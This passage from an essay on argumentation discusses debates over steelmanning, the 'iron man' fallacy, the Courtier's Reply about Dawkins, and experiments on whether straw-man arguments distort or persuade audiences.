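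Some early readers of *Better Disagreement* had doubts about saying a steel man aloud. One compared it to handing an enemy soldier a bazooka because his sword looks feeble. The enemy, this reader argued, has no reason to trust the weapon and will resent the insult to his blacksmiths. The reader advised people to keep the steel man (level 7) to themselves, at least at first, and to argue aloud at level 6.

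A commenter in the same discussion argued that Ben ought to announce the stronger argument if he can't refute it, because he may have to change his mind. If he can refute it, the commenter thought, announcing it brings nobody closer to the truth, and he might as well refute what Ana said. The commenter is right about arguments Ben can't refute, but announcing one he can refute can also help. Another reader pointed out that if Ben refutes only the original, Ana may think of the stronger version on her way home, decide that she lost only because she put it badly, and keep her view.

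Ozy Brennan's essay "Against Steelmanning" (2016) turned these doubts into a general objection, using an example about a Marxist and a liberal. Brendan Mooney, a commenter who has taught undergraduates to read charitably, takes its lesson to be that if you put someone's argument in the form that seems strongest to you, you can miss what they are saying, including their most important insight. For example, when a Marxist says that employers exploit their workers, a liberal might change this into the claim that many wages are unfairly low, which she knows how to defend. But the Marxist thinks employers exploit well-paid workers too, so the liberal has removed the part of his view that she most needed to hear. Govier saw the same danger in strong charity, which can lead us to make other people's views resemble our own.

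Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who founded LessWrong, commented on Brennan's essay that steelmanning "is not a tool of understanding and communication", but that the Ideological Turing Test is. He thought steelmanning was useful mainly to people who have heard only a bad version of an idea. Someone who has heard quantum mechanics explained by Deepak Chopra, the alternative-medicine author, should ask what a smart physicist might say before dismissing the subject as nonsense. Similarly, if Ben had heard only Colin, he should wonder what a sensible supporter of the closure would say, but he can listen to Ana because she is in the room.

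The comment, which Bensinger reprints, allows two exceptions. Ben may say which nearby claim would be most plausible on his own assumptions, to show Ana what those assumptions are. Or, if he believes the better argument, he may accept her conclusion for that reason and ask whether they can move on. She may say no. If she plans to use the nearby town's figures later to estimate how much extra the shops here would take, it matters to her that Ben accepts those figures as well as the conclusion.

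In 2017 Yudkowsky added that steelmanning "usually ends up as weakmanning by comparison", meaning that the critic's improved version is usually worse than the argument the other person had. A commenter on Davis's 2024 post explains how this can happen to a careful critic. Suppose Ana has five reasons for the closure. In her one minute at the meeting, she leaves out one because it seems too obvious and two because they would take too long. She puts the other two imperfectly, and Ben slightly misunderstands them. He then strengthens what he heard. The result may be weaker than Ana's full case, and Ben can't find out unless he tries to state her view and she corrects him.

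Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, complained in 2017 that it was very unsatisfying to engage with steel men of his arguments, which "rarely resemble my actual views". He tries to understand and address the most important premises behind someone's most important decisions. This is one man's report, but he is well placed to judge whether a steel man resembles his view.

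Karnofsky and Yudkowsky mostly object to what a steel man does to a conversation. Bensinger also objects that it obscures what the other person believes. In 2018 he wrote that "What belief does this person have?" is a factual question, and that steelmanning and charity tempt people to treat it as a game in which they divide points fairly among the players. If a critic replaces someone's false belief with a better one, both of them will find it harder to notice the mistake, and the critic will find it harder to explain what the person does next. If Ben decides that Colin must really be worried about air quality, he won't understand why Colin keeps photographing tree stumps.

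By 2022 Bensinger advised organising most arguments around learning about the topic, trying to pass each other's Ideological Turing Tests, and looking for cruxes, the points on which one side or the other would change its mind. He called steelmanning a useful but niche skill that helps people think in unconventional ways. He was more critical of the word "charity" because it conflates being friendly to people with having accurate beliefs about them. Critics who say they are being charitable may be trying to find the speaker's true view, improve it or simply be polite, and may not know which, whereas those who say they are steelmanning at least announce that they are changing the argument.

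Bensinger suggests separating these goals by practising cases where they conflict. One can be kind by reading a person as saying something less plausible, or write a steel man while openly saying that the original claim is false. Ben could do the second by saying that fumes did not kill the elms, and that Colin's best case would be about people's lungs.

The psychologist Ed Clint objects to steelmanning on moral grounds in Skeptic Ink's *Against Steelmanning* (2018). He argues that a straw man is wrong because it dishonestly misrepresents someone, not because the substitute argument is weak. If a critic reports an argument fairly and refutes it, the person who made the argument is responsible for its flaws. On this view, a steel man is wrong for the same reason as a straw man, since it also misrepresents the person, though by improving the argument. Clint also finds it condescending to tell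 people what the correct version of their own position is, and he asks why a critic who chooses the argument himself needs the other person at all.

The complaint about dishonesty applies to a critic who passes off his own work as Ana's, but not to Ben if he tells the meeting that he added the five extra towns. The complaint about condescension is harder to answer, because Ana may feel patronised even if Ben says the improvement is his. Clint himself approves of steelmanning as a written exercise with no opponent present.

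### The case for steelmanning

Zack Davis replied to Bensinger in January 2024 with *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche*. He says the Ideological Turing Test measures how well you can model somebody else's model of the world, but he usually wants to know about the world itself. He couldn't pass as a believer in extrasensory perception. He regards this as a real gap in his knowledge, but he doesn't think filling it is worth his time because he already has strong reasons to think the belief is false.

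He also doesn't want people to have to pass his test before they criticise him, because that would make it harder for them to tell him about his mistakes. This is a good argument, since a baker who knows that his flour arrives at noon on Saturdays can point out a problem with Ana's plan even if he can't repeat her case for it. But Bensinger's post doesn't make the test a condition for criticism, and his own list puts learning about the topic first. Davis claims that anyone who is learning about the topic will steelman as a matter of course. When someone makes a flawed criticism of his ideas, he wants to fix it and see whether the repaired version exposes a weakness, because he would learn nothing from rebutting only the flawed one.

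Davis compares this to writing software. When a colleague or an AI assistant suggests a change to his code, he often edits it before accepting it, and programmers do this so routinely that they have no name for it. Each side knows things the other doesn't, so the code gets better as it passes back and forth. Davis offers this comparison as an answer to Yudkowsky's advice to think up better arguments by yourself and not "drag the other person into it".

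The comparison suits a joint project where nobody minds who wrote which line, but it suits other disputes less well. Programmers can run the code to see whether a change improved it, but Ben can only judge for himself whether his version of Ana's argument is better, and he dislikes her conclusion. A reader of *Better Disagreement* admitted to favouring their own creations and suspected that most people do the same.

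Davis accepts that some people who think they are steelmanning an argument make it worse. He recommends the Ideological Turing Test for them, and he would also ask anyone who keeps attacking straw men to repeat back what Davis said. But he thinks a discussion that needs this remedy has something wrong with it, and that ordinary reading comprehension should usually be enough.

A commenter asked how anyone could improve an idea without understanding it first. Davis agreed that someone who doesn't understand an argument at all should say so and not try to improve it. But he said that understanding comes in degrees, and that he can often follow a comment well enough to get something useful from it, even if he could never have written it himself. Another commenter went further and argued that a steel man needn't be faithful to the original argument or even stronger than it, because its purpose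 is to suggest possibilities worth thinking about. That is a coherent use of steelmanning, but a critic who adopts it is no longer answering an opponent.

Davis also complains that the rationalists reversed their advice. He writes that in 2008 they told people to fix opponents' arguments because that produces truth, and in 2017 they told people to stop because Yudkowsky and Karnofsky were on record against it. This is unfair to Yudkowsky, who did mention that they were on record but gave reasons in the same remark. Among them were that a steel man is usually weaker than the real argument and that it is false to pretend someone has a good argument when they don't. He was also objecting to steelmanning people, and he left room for thinking up better arguments on one's own.

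Yudkowsky repeated his objection on Lex Fridman's podcast, which prompted JP Addison to write *In favor of steelmanning* (2023). Addison defends steelmanning as a way to learn what other people know. In his example, a sad person who doesn't much like dogs is told by a friend to get one. If he tried to pass the friend's test, he would concentrate on how joyful dogs are, which doesn't appeal to him. If he instead concentrates on the part that seems strongest to him, that the friend's dog lies beside her and makes the house feel less empty, he realises that he should get a cat.

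This is the third act, replacing the conclusion, and it plainly did the man some good. But his friend has not won the argument about dogs, and he shouldn't tell her that he refuted or accepted her view. Addison calls a steel man "fanfiction of your idea", says that "strongest" means strongest according to the person building it, and asks people to say when they are steelmanning. In conversation he would aim for something closer to the Ideological Turing Test, and steelman afterwards in private notes. Messinger, commenting on Addison's post more than ten years after her essay, liked the word "fanfiction" because it removes the suggestion that the critic can state your views better than you can.

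Even a private steel man takes time to build. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *In favor of steelmanning* asked why anyone would build a better argument when they could look one up. Ben can't look up what Ana would say about this street, but he would probably learn more about whether closures help shops from someone who has studied fifty towns than from an evening spent improving Ana's one example. Mill similarly advised hearing the other side from people who believe it.

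The best evidence against Yudkowsky's claim that steelmanning doesn't help communication is an anecdote from a reader of Bensinger's post. The reader had argued about free will with a religious person for over an hour, defending compatibilism, the view that people can have free will even if earlier events determine everything they do. At the very end, the religious person said that the reader had to be right in some sense, because humans have free will although God has perfect knowledge of the future. The religious person had resisted only because they thought the reader's way of putting it was dangerously misleading. The reader thinks that if the other person had offered this version sooner, they could have spent the hour on their real differences.

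A faithful restatement might not have helped here, because it would have kept the reader's scientific vocabulary, which the religious person objected to. Translating the view into the listener's own beliefs, with God's foreknowledge in place of physical causes, uncovered the agreement. Yudkowsky's first exception covers this, since it lets a critic say what the nearest plausible claim would be on his own assumptions. The story suggests that the exception is more useful than he implies. But it is a single case, told by one of the two people involved, and a question such as "what do you think I'm getting wrong?" might have ended the argument just as quickly.

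### Positions and people

Some readers thought each side was right about different situations. A commenter on Davis's post proposed that steelmanning is best for positions rather than for people. Finding the strongest arguments for and against a claim is a basic part of working out whether it is true. Understanding a particular person matters when you want to persuade them, negotiate with them or work with them.

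This fits the clear cases. A council officer who has to advise on the closure should collect the best arguments on each side, whether or not Ana made them. Lawyers preparing a case are in a similar position, since the other side or the judge may raise a new argument. The Volokh Conspiracy's *"Steelmanning" and Interpretive Charity*, a law professor's post, recommends steelmanning as an exercise for this purpose. The author notes that people who agree in principle often fail to do it, because they believe they already know the strongest arguments against them and that all of them are bad.

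To reach a compromise with Ana, Ben needs to know what she cares about. Perhaps she mentioned shop takings only because she thought the council would listen to that, and she really wants somewhere for children to play. Ben could then offer to close the square behind the church, and she might accept. A steel man based on the takings of six towns would not have led him to that offer.

The distinction also explains much of the quarrel. Davis fixes a flawed criticism to work on a question about his own ideas, without claiming to report what the critic thinks, while Karnofsky complains that others have misreported what he thinks. But the two kinds of question overlap, because people are one of the main ways we learn about positions. If Ana has studied closures for years, she may know the strongest argument for one, and Ben can learn it only by understanding her. The free will conversation had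 the opposite problem, since it was about the world but stalled over how one person had phrased things.

Mooney doubts that anyone chooses between the two in the middle of a conversation. He compares conversation to riding a skateboard, where you balance by feel instead of asking yourself every few seconds whether to lean left or right. That seems true of a good conversation, where Ana can correct Ben as they go. But when Ben is writing, he has time to choose, and Ana can't interrupt him.

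Published criticism of a named author is the hardest case for the reconciliation. Suppose Ana argues in the local paper that the council should close the street, and Ben replies the following week. Some readers want to know whether the council should close it, others want to know whether Ana's article gave a good reason to think so, and many want to know both. If Ben answers only a faithful restatement of the article, readers may conclude that he has refuted the whole case for closure. If he answers only his steel man, they may credit Ana with research she never did, or believe he has answered her article when he hardly discussed it.

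A critic can answer the argument the opponent gave first, and then a stronger one. A commenter on *Better Disagreement* says that good academic philosophers first show that the author's central point fails, then suggest how to improve the position, and then refute the improved version. Graham allows a critic to argue against something slightly different from what the author said if the author seems to have missed the heart of the matter, but says the critic should be explicit about it. Following both pieces of advice, Ben would quote Ana's sentence about the nearby town, explain why one town proves little, say that he has looked at five more, and then object to the argument based on all six. A reader could check the first part against Ana's article and the rest against Ben's figures.

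This keeps the two questions apart, but it leaves open how far Ben should improve the argument. He can repair nearly any argument further, and each repair moves him further from the article he is reviewing. Noah Smith, an economics blogger, faced this problem when a *Washington Post* editor asked him to write a series making the strongest possible case for Donald Trump's economic proposals. According to Noahpinion's *Against steelmanning*, the editor reasoned that readers would find criticism more persuasive if they had first seen the proposals at their best. Smith refused, and in his subtitle he warns against trying to make arguments look stronger than they are.

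A critic writing about a named person's plan can repair the reasoning and look for better arguments, but he should keep the plan's conclusion or tell readers plainly that he has moved on to another proposal. Suppose a politician wants to tax nearly all imports. The strongest case for a tariff might support a small, temporary one that protects a single industry. That case defends a different policy, and voters who read it would know less about what they were voting for. The critic could fairly add better evidence for the tariff the politician did propose, provided he told readers that he had added it.

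## When is it fair to answer a weak argument or to decline to improve it?

Noah Smith refused to write the strongest case for Trump's economic proposals because he didn't want to make arguments look stronger than they are. In *Don't Feed The Trolls*, Aikin and Casey develop a theory from a similar worry. They argue that improving someone's argument is sometimes a fallacy, and that it can be better to judge a poor argument as it stands or leave it alone.

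### The iron man

Aikin and Casey call the improved argument an iron man. It takes two speakers and often an audience. Speaker A offers an argument or a position that can't be defended. Speaker B then reconstructs A's case in a form that is easier to defend and presents it as what A was saying. A steel man, which a critic builds, can be an iron man, but in their main example B is A's ally.

They don't object to every iron man. They accept that the truth is more likely to come out against a strong opponent, so someone who doesn't meet one may have to construct one. They also think that members of underrepresented groups may need a generous hearing. Their objection is that the fault they find in the straw man has a counterpart. A straw man excludes arguments that deserve attention, and an iron man can include arguments that don't. They call this a fallacy of inclusion, and say an iron man is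 wrong in any of four situations:

1. The original argument is clearly unlikely to be relevant or successful.
2. Improving and answering it will clearly take more time than there is, and more important issues are waiting.
3. There is time, and the argument may have something in it, but answering this speaker now will clearly encourage more bad arguments.
4. The improved version makes the argument's earlier critics look as if they attacked a straw man.

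In the first three situations, the iron man wastes time or rewards bad habits, but wasting time is not an error in reasoning. Suppose Ben spends twenty minutes of the town meeting turning Colin's theory about the elms into an argument about air quality. The other residents may be annoyed, but if Ben says what he is doing, nobody has to leave with a false belief about what Colin said.

The fourth situation does involve an error, because the defender defends a substitute and acts as though the original had withstood the criticism. A critic who uses a straw man makes a similar error by refuting a substitute and acting as though the original had been refuted. The defender's audience comes to believe that a sound criticism failed, which is as misleading as believing that an unsound one succeeded.

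### Eric Cantor and Reagan's taxes

Aikin and Casey's main example is Stahl's *The Majority Leader* (2012), a CBS *60 Minutes* profile of Eric Cantor, then the Republican majority leader in the House of Representatives. Lesley Stahl asked Cantor whether he was ready to compromise, and pointed out that his idol, Ronald Reagan, had done so. Cantor answered that Reagan never compromised his principles. Stahl said that Reagan had raised taxes, although not raising them was one of his principles, and Cantor replied that Reagan "also cut taxes". As she pressed him, his press secretary called out from off camera that what she was saying wasn't true and that he didn't want to let it stand. Stahl then told viewers that Reagan had cut taxes but had also pushed through several increases, including one during the recession of 1982.

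Steve Benen, a blogger at the *Washington Monthly*, criticised the interruption. Jim Hoft, a conservative blogger, replied that Stahl had not been honest. He pointed out that the top income tax rate fell from 70 percent when Reagan took office to 28 percent by 1986, and accused Democrats of pretending that Reagan's tax increases had equalled his cuts.

Hoft is right that Reagan's tax increases and cuts weren't equal. According to The New Republic's *Cantorland*, the increases came to $132.7 billion and the cuts to $275.1 billion, a net cut of $142.4 billion. But Stahl had said only that Reagan raised taxes. If the press secretary was denying that, Hoft replaced the false claim that Reagan never raised taxes with the true claim that he cut them more than he raised them. Anyone who mistakes the true claim for the original will think Stahl was disputing it and had either missed the point or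 lied. Aikin and Casey conclude that improving Cantor's side makes a straw man of Stahl's. Lewiński's reporter made the same mistake when he gave Ana an exemption for vans and so made Ben's question about the baker look foolish.

Benen answered Hoft by returning to what Stahl had said. Whether Reagan signed tax increases is a question of fact, and Bruce Bartlett, a former Reagan official, had counted twelve. Benen added that Cantor's side could fairly have said that Reagan raised taxes reluctantly, as a compromise with congressional Democrats. That defence is much better than the press secretary's outburst, but it concedes Stahl's point that Reagan compromised.

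Aikin and Casey wrongly say that Cantor denied that Reagan ever raised taxes. In the transcript, Cantor says only that Reagan also cut them, and the press secretary makes the flat denial. Cantor's reply was already close to Hoft's version, so Hoft improved it very little.

It isn't certain what the press secretary was denying either. The Washington Examiner's *Cantor got it right on Reagan in '60 Minutes' interview* agrees that Reagan raised taxes, but suggests that the press secretary was disputing Stahl's other claim, that this broke one of Reagan's principles. It quotes the Reagan historian Steven Hayward, who says that Reagan was firm about taxes on income and investment but less so about excise taxes and business tax breaks. The press secretary may instead have been denying that Reagan compromised, since Stahl's last words before the interruption were "But he did compromise". On either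 of these readings, a supporter who explained that Reagan had kept to his principles would be interpreting the press secretary's claim, not improving it. So a charge of iron-manning, like a charge of straw-manning, requires first establishing what the speaker said.

Hoft's accusation against Stahl fails on any of these readings. Stahl had told viewers in the same broadcast that Reagan cut taxes, so she was not pretending otherwise.

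### Two philosophy students

Aikin and Casey also compare two imaginary classes. In one, Alfredo objects to John Rawls's "original position", a thought experiment in which people choose principles for their society without knowing who they will be in it. Alfredo asks how we could know what would interest us if we knew nothing about ourselves. Professor Zoccolo calls this an interesting point and restates it as the objection that Rawls ignores how our social relations make us who we are. Aikin and Casey admit that Alfredo probably didn't mean this, but they approve of the restatement because it shows him how to improve his contributions.

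In the other class, Professor Barleycorn explains Descartes's argument that a powerful demon might be deceiving us about nearly everything. Bradley says he once dreamed that a demon made him do terrible things to chickens, and woke to find that he had done them. He had been drinking cough syrup with beer, and he wonders whether Descartes had the same problem. Aikin and Casey think he deserves only a brief reply. An ingenious teacher could find a point about dreams and evidence in his story, but she would be doing the work for him and using up the other students' class time. If she did this every week, students would learn that they don't need to do the reading.

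Alfredo had objected to the text, so there was something to improve. He was also present and could have said that the professor had misunderstood him. That safeguard matters because Zoccolo's version has a drawback. Rawls had an answer to the question Alfredo asked, which is that people can want things like income and freedom without knowing what they will use them for. A teacher who replaces the question with a grander one may never give the student that answer.

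When Aikin and Casey presented these ideas at a conference, some of the audience thought they had been too hard on the iron man. *OSSA Day 3*, a post on their blog The Non Sequitur, lists the objections. Lewiński asked whether a speaker could improve an opponent's argument and then defeat the better version, and Hoppmann asked whether we shouldn't read arguments at their best by default. Aikin and Casey's criteria leave room for Lewiński's proposal if the speaker says whose version is whose. Hoppmann's default is harder to accept for someone like Bradley. *Straw Men, Iron Men, and Argumentative Virtue* (Aikin and Casey 2016) says that the difference between good and bad iron-manning clarifies the limits of open-mindedness.

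### Reasons to answer the weak version

Sometimes the critic wants to know how well a particular person has argued. Aikin and Casey say that we often have to evaluate "just this argument from this arguer", even if the argument could be stronger. Govier rejected strong charity for a similar reason. Campolo, another member of the conference audience, said that people whose arguments others improve don't find out how little they know. Bondy, also in the audience, added that some of them can get elected. If Colin stands for the council, voters have good reason to want to know how he thinks, and a tidied version of the elm theory would hide that from them.

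A weak argument may also be the one that most people believe. If forty of Ana's fifty supporters think exhaust fumes killed the elms, Ben helps the town by explaining that a fungus did, even if Ana never mentions trees. Aikin and Casey accept this use of the weak man because bad arguments can have many adherents and crowd out better ones.

A critic also has reason to answer the version of a view that drives policy. The *New Republic* article says it might have been unfair to dwell on Reagan's tax increases if Republicans had held the milder view that a president may raise taxes as long as he cuts them overall. But they held that raising taxes is never acceptable, and Cantor told Stahl that Republicans would not support tax increases. A critic who answered the milder view would have addressed a position that was not up for a vote.

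The same would be true in Ana's town if the council drafted an order closing the street to "all vehicles". Ben's point about ambulances would then be a strong objection. Ana could reply that she would have worded the order differently, but the council's order would still keep ambulances out.

Both of these reasons depend on facts that a critic can get wrong. It is convenient for Ben to think that most of his opponents believe the silliest thing any of them has said, so he should have some evidence, such as a survey or the text of the order.

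Lack of time is the most common excuse, and nobody can answer everything. Aikin and Casey think that thoughtful replies to people who only want to hijack a discussion only cause trouble. They cite research on the "Nasty Effect", which found that readers who see rude or irrelevant comments below an article remember the article less accurately. This suggests that such comments do harm, but it doesn't show that answering them makes the harm worse. Lack of time is still a good excuse for saying little, but it isn't evidence that a view the critic had no time to examine is false.

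### The Courtier's Reply

These defences all appeared in a quarrel over Richard Dawkins's book *The God Delusion* (2006). In the London Review of Books, the literary theorist Terry Eagleton asked whether Dawkins had read Eriugena on subjectivity, Rahner on grace or Moltmann on hope. He accused Dawkins of attacking "vulgar caricatures" of faith. Even if religion is false, Eagleton wrote, its critics have a moral obligation to confront the case for it "at its most persuasive".

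The biologist PZ Myers replied to complaints of this kind in December 2006 on his blog, Pharyngula. He imagined a courtier defending the emperor who has no clothes. The courtier is exasperated that Dawkins calls the emperor naked without having read the learned works on the leather of the emperor's boots and the luminescence of his feathered hat. Myers called this the Courtier's Reply, which became a popular label for answering a critic by listing books the critic hasn't read.

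The parody makes a good point, which the philosopher A. C. Grayling put more plainly in a letter about Eagleton's review. Someone who rejects the premises of a set of views needn't study the ideas that others base on them. For example, if the stars don't determine our character, there is no point in comparing the different systems of astrology. Similarly, if the council has no legal power to close the main street, Ben can say so without considering Ana's figures. His objection defeats every argument for the council closing it, including those he hasn't heard.

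But some of what a critic hasn't read is relevant to the argument. Dangerous Idea's *The Courtier's Reply* (2011) points out that anyone can see whether the emperor is naked by looking, and that whether Myers's defence works depends on which parts of theism matter to Dawkins's arguments. Dawkins could ignore Rahner's account of grace because it takes God's existence for granted. But an argument that God exists bears on what Dawkins denies, and so does a different account of what God is. Dawkins's main argument, the one Wielenberg tried to repair, is about an improbable designer, but Eagleton replied that Christians don't think of God as a very large object or a superior manufacturer. If he is right, the argument may not apply to their God. Eagleton's list of theologians invited Myers's parody, but the parody doesn't answer this objection.

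Some unbelievers also reject the parody as an argument. In Evolving Thoughts' *inherit the windbags*, an agnostic objects that it presumes the stronger forms of belief don't exist or don't matter, which is what the two sides disagree about. In The Secular Frontier's *The Courtier’s Reply as Post-Theistic Attitude, Not Fallacy* (2014), an atheist reads it charitably as expressing an attitude. He asks believers to imagine that most of the world accepts something they find absurd, that scholars spend their careers defending it, and that they themselves would rather talk about anything else. He sympathises with the impatience, but thinks that it refutes nothing and that some arguments for God deserve a serious answer.

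Daniel Dennett offered a better defence of Dawkins in 2007, in a letter to The New York Review of Books. The biologist H. Allen Orr had complained in that magazine that Dawkins failed to engage with serious religious thought. Dennett answered that the book was for the general religious public and dealt with the arguments they hear from the pulpit and on television. He said that preachers also ignore the subtleties of the theologians. He had also read a good deal of recent religious thought himself and found nearly all of it dreadful.

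Eagleton had already disputed the claim about ordinary believers. He thought that huge numbers of people hold something like the theology he described, and that Dawkins was wrong to treat it as limited to a small group. Neither he nor Dennett measured how common that theology is. But Eagleton mentioned that nearly half of Americans expect the Second Coming soon, which suggests that the beliefs Dawkins attacked were common enough to be worth attacking.

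Orr's reply to Dennett is the best answer to this defence, because it holds even if Dennett was right about the pulpits. Dawkins said he was targeting every form of what he called the God Hypothesis, not just popular religion, and he included deism, the belief in a creator who doesn't intervene. His central chapter is titled "Why There Almost Certainly Is No God", and he called his main argument unanswerable. An author who claims to have refuted every version can't excuse himself by saying he meant only the common one. Orr also denied that a popular book has to avoid the best thinking on its subject. Dawkins's own book *The Selfish Gene* had explained the work of the leading evolutionary theorists to general readers.

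Dennett still had a fair complaint. His letter asked which religious thinkers Dawkins should have answered, and Orr's reply named no argument that Dawkins had missed. Dennett protested in *Open Letter to H. Allen Orr* (2007) that he had asked twice. Critics who say that a stronger argument exists should be able to state it so that others can judge whether it is stronger, just as people who complain of a straw man should be able to quote what they really said.

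### Is it enough to say which version you are answering?

The reasons for answering a weak argument hold only if the critic says which version he is answering and claims to have refuted only that one. Skeptic Ink's *The Use and Misuse of “Straw Men” in Argumentation* sets the same limit but otherwise lets a critic attack any argument, even one he invented.

There is an exception when the objection also works against the real view. In the article's example, a biologist thinks a creationist believes the Earth is 4,000 years old, and she cites evidence from rocks to argue against him. He actually believes it is about 6,000 years old, but the evidence counts just as heavily against that view, so he can't dismiss her argument as a straw man.

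The condition also limits what a bystander can complain about. In a passage excerpted in The Secular Frontier's *Jerry Coyne on Atheists Criticizing Other Atheists*, Luke Muehlhauser says that an argument that misses your philosophy but fits other people's probably wasn't intended for you. If an author tells his readers he is writing about television preachers, a liberal theologian can fairly say that his attack doesn't apply to her own beliefs, but not that it is a straw man.

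A critic who keeps to the condition doesn't commit the fallacy, but he has to keep to it throughout. Ben might begin a column by saying that he is answering only Colin, spend a page on the elms, and end by concluding that the street should stay open. His opening sentence wouldn't excuse that conclusion. Dawkins's case is similar, except that Dennett supplied the modest description of the book afterwards.

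A critic can also keep to the condition and still mislead people by what he chooses to write about. Suppose Ben writes a column every week about another of Colin's theories, quoting it exactly and saying that he is answering only Colin. None of the columns contains a fallacy, but after ten weeks his readers know a lot about elms and nothing about shop takings. As Alexander's inoculation effect would predict, they may also be suspicious of Ana's argument when they finally hear it. Ben owes his readers nothing more if he only wants people to stop repeating Colin's theories, but if he wants them to vote against the closure, he has to tell them about Ana's figures and answer those too.

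## Do straw men persuade people, and does fair restatement help?

Alexander's inoculation effect is a prediction about readers, and so is Dennett's claim that people are more receptive to critics who restate their views fairly. Since 2009, psychologists, linguists and political scientists have begun to test a few such predictions. Some have also tested the earlier step of whether people can describe an opposing view when they try.

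### Can people describe the other side?

Yeomans tested this with a political imitation game in *The straw man effect* (2022). Supporters and opponents of Obamacare, the 2010 US health care law, described the most common arguments for and against it, with an incentive to do so well. Each person therefore wrote some arguments they believed and some they could only imitate. Yeomans then used language-processing software to compare the imitations with genuine arguments and find what the imitators had missed.

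The game is close to Caplan's Ideological Turing Test, except that the contestants were ordinary partisans. They weren't very good at simulating the other side, and they also had trouble telling genuine arguments from imitations. That is a problem for the test, because if Ana's supporters are poor judges, Ben might pass as one of them without understanding them well.

The imitations were generally less extreme than the genuine arguments, which is surprising because the textbook straw man exaggerates. Ben turned a Saturday closure into a total ban, and Arlene claimed Bob wanted to abolish industry. But a description can also misrepresent a view by making it too mild. Someone who thinks a law violates their liberty won't recognise their view in a complaint about paperwork. Brennan's liberal similarly understates the Marxist's claim about exploitation when she hears it as a complaint about low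 wages.

People who knew more about politics were better at describing their own side but no better at describing the other. So Ben can't assume that following the closure debate closely has taught him what Ana thinks, especially if he has done so mostly among people who agree with him.

Yeomans measured how accurately people can describe the other side when they have a reason to get it right. In a debate, people have a reason to exaggerate, and his results don't tell us how often they do. The results do suggest that a critic can misdescribe an opponent even while trying to be fair.

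### Do distortions change what people think an opponent believes?

When Ben misstates Ana's proposal, the audience may misunderstand it, turn against it, or both. Somer-Topcu and Tavits (2020), in *Message Distortion as a Campaign Strategy*, studied the misunderstanding in election campaigns. In one of their examples, Theresa May, the British Conservative prime minister, told voters that Labour wanted "uncontrolled migration", although Labour's 2015 manifesto said that immigration "needs to be properly controlled" and the party still took a cautious line in 2017.

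The study began with 17 elections in nine European countries, using records of how newspapers reported the parties' statements about themselves and each other in the last month of each campaign. For the two largest parties in each country, it compared these reports with surveys in which voters placed the parties on a scale from 0 (far left) to 10 (far right). Voters placed a party less accurately when its rival had described its position differently from how the party itself did. The effect was somewhat stronger among the rival's supporters, but it also appeared among independents, supporters of third parties and even the party's own supporters.

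A weakness of this comparison is that Somer-Topcu and Tavits use the party's own messages to judge both whether a description of the party is a distortion and whether voters are accurate. If a party planned to cut pensions but denied it, a rival who told the truth would count as distorting the party's message, and voters who believed the rival would count as misinformed.

Their experiment avoids most of this problem. In autumn 2019 they showed British participants a message from Labour or the Conservatives about immigration or the environment. Some participants read only that message, while others also read the rival party's version, which made the position sound more extreme. The second group had a less accurate view of the first party's position. This happened on both issues, whichever party did the distorting, and again among the distorted party's own supporters.

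These participants had read the party's own words and still moved towards the rival's account. Somer-Topcu and Tavits had predicted that people who hear two descriptions may settle on a view between them. Similarly, a resident who hears Ana propose a Saturday closure and Ben attack a total ban may decide that Ana wants somewhat more than she admits, and Ana would then have to spend time denying it.

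But the researchers measured beliefs about where a party stands, not support for it. They cite other work suggesting that parties lose support when they seem extreme, so the misunderstanding may well reduce support for the party. They did not test whether a straw man makes people prefer the critic's side.

### Does a straw man win people over?

Bizer, Kozak and Holterman published some of the first experiments on this question in 2009, in *The persuasiveness of the straw man rhetorical technique*. Participants read statements from two fictitious candidates for public office, then chose a candidate. For some participants, one of the statements contained a straw man. The researchers also varied how much the election mattered by telling some participants it was in their own state and others it was in a distant one.

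According to Younis's summary, the straw man made no difference in the sample as a whole. It helped the candidate when the election was far away but had no effect when it was in the participant's own state. The researchers argue that people with little at stake don't read carefully, so they miss the substitution.

A second experiment looked at personality, holding the relevance of the election constant. The straw man persuaded people with a high "need for structure", meaning that they like to settle on an opinion quickly, more than people with a low one. Again, it had no effect across the whole sample. Published summaries of this result disagree about which group was more easily persuaded. Younis's version fits the careless-reading explanation, while the opposite version would count against it.

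If the explanation is right, Ben's ambulance reply would work better on a newspaper reader two counties away than on the baker, who has to decide how to get his flour in. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on a difference between subgroups in one set of experiments. The later researchers discussed here did not test it, because they did not vary how much the topic mattered to the reader.

### How the wording hides a straw man

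Schumann, Zufferey and Oswald, linguists in Switzerland, studied why some straw men are easier to miss than others. In *What makes a straw man acceptable?* (2019), they gave French speakers short dialogues between Barbara and Alexandre. One dialogue opens with an argument about young parents and their "financial charges", which Lewiński also discusses, and in some versions Alexandre's reply distorts that argument.

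They tested three things:

- **Which part of the view the critic distorts.** Participants accepted a straw man more readily when it attacked Barbara's reason than when it attacked her conclusion. The researchers think that this is because a person can reject one reason for a proposal and still accept the proposal, so the disagreement is less obvious.
- **Whether the critic signals that he is repeating someone.** The French word *puisque*, roughly "since", tells the listener that what follows is something the other person has already said. Participants accepted the distortion less readily when Alexandre introduced it with *puisque* than when he simply put it in the next sentence.
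- **How close the distortion stays to the original words.** Participants accepted "having a child means financial ruin", which changes one phrase, more readily than "it is only about the money", which attributes a hidden motive to Barbara.

The last result explains why the diner who answered "bland" with "inedible" was hard to catch. A reply that repeats most of the speaker's sentence sounds familiar, and the researchers suggest that people therefore process it less carefully.

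In 2021 the same researchers tested *puisque* against three other French words for "since" or "as", with 162 participants. *Puisque* gave the strongest warning and *comme* gave none. The researchers attribute this to speakers often using *puisque* to distance themselves from a reason they are repeating, while *comme* is neutral. The results may not carry over to English, because Schumann and Zufferey (2020) found that such words differ between languages as well as within them.

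Participants preferred the undistorted replies throughout. In the 2021 experiments, their agreement with Alexandre was 0.7 to 1 point lower on a six-point scale when he used a straw man. This is to some extent good news about people's judgment, as it is often taken to be, but the dialogues make the comparison hard to interpret. In the straw man version of the dialogue about young parents, Alexandre says the family allowance should be raised, since it is only about the money. In the fair version, his reason is that parents are under economic pressure.

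The fair Alexandre agrees with Barbara, while the unfair one sneers at her. Most participants tended to agree with Barbara, so they had a reason to prefer the fair reply even if they never noticed a distortion. A better test would compare an unfair criticism of Barbara with a fair one, such as the objection that the state can't afford a larger allowance.

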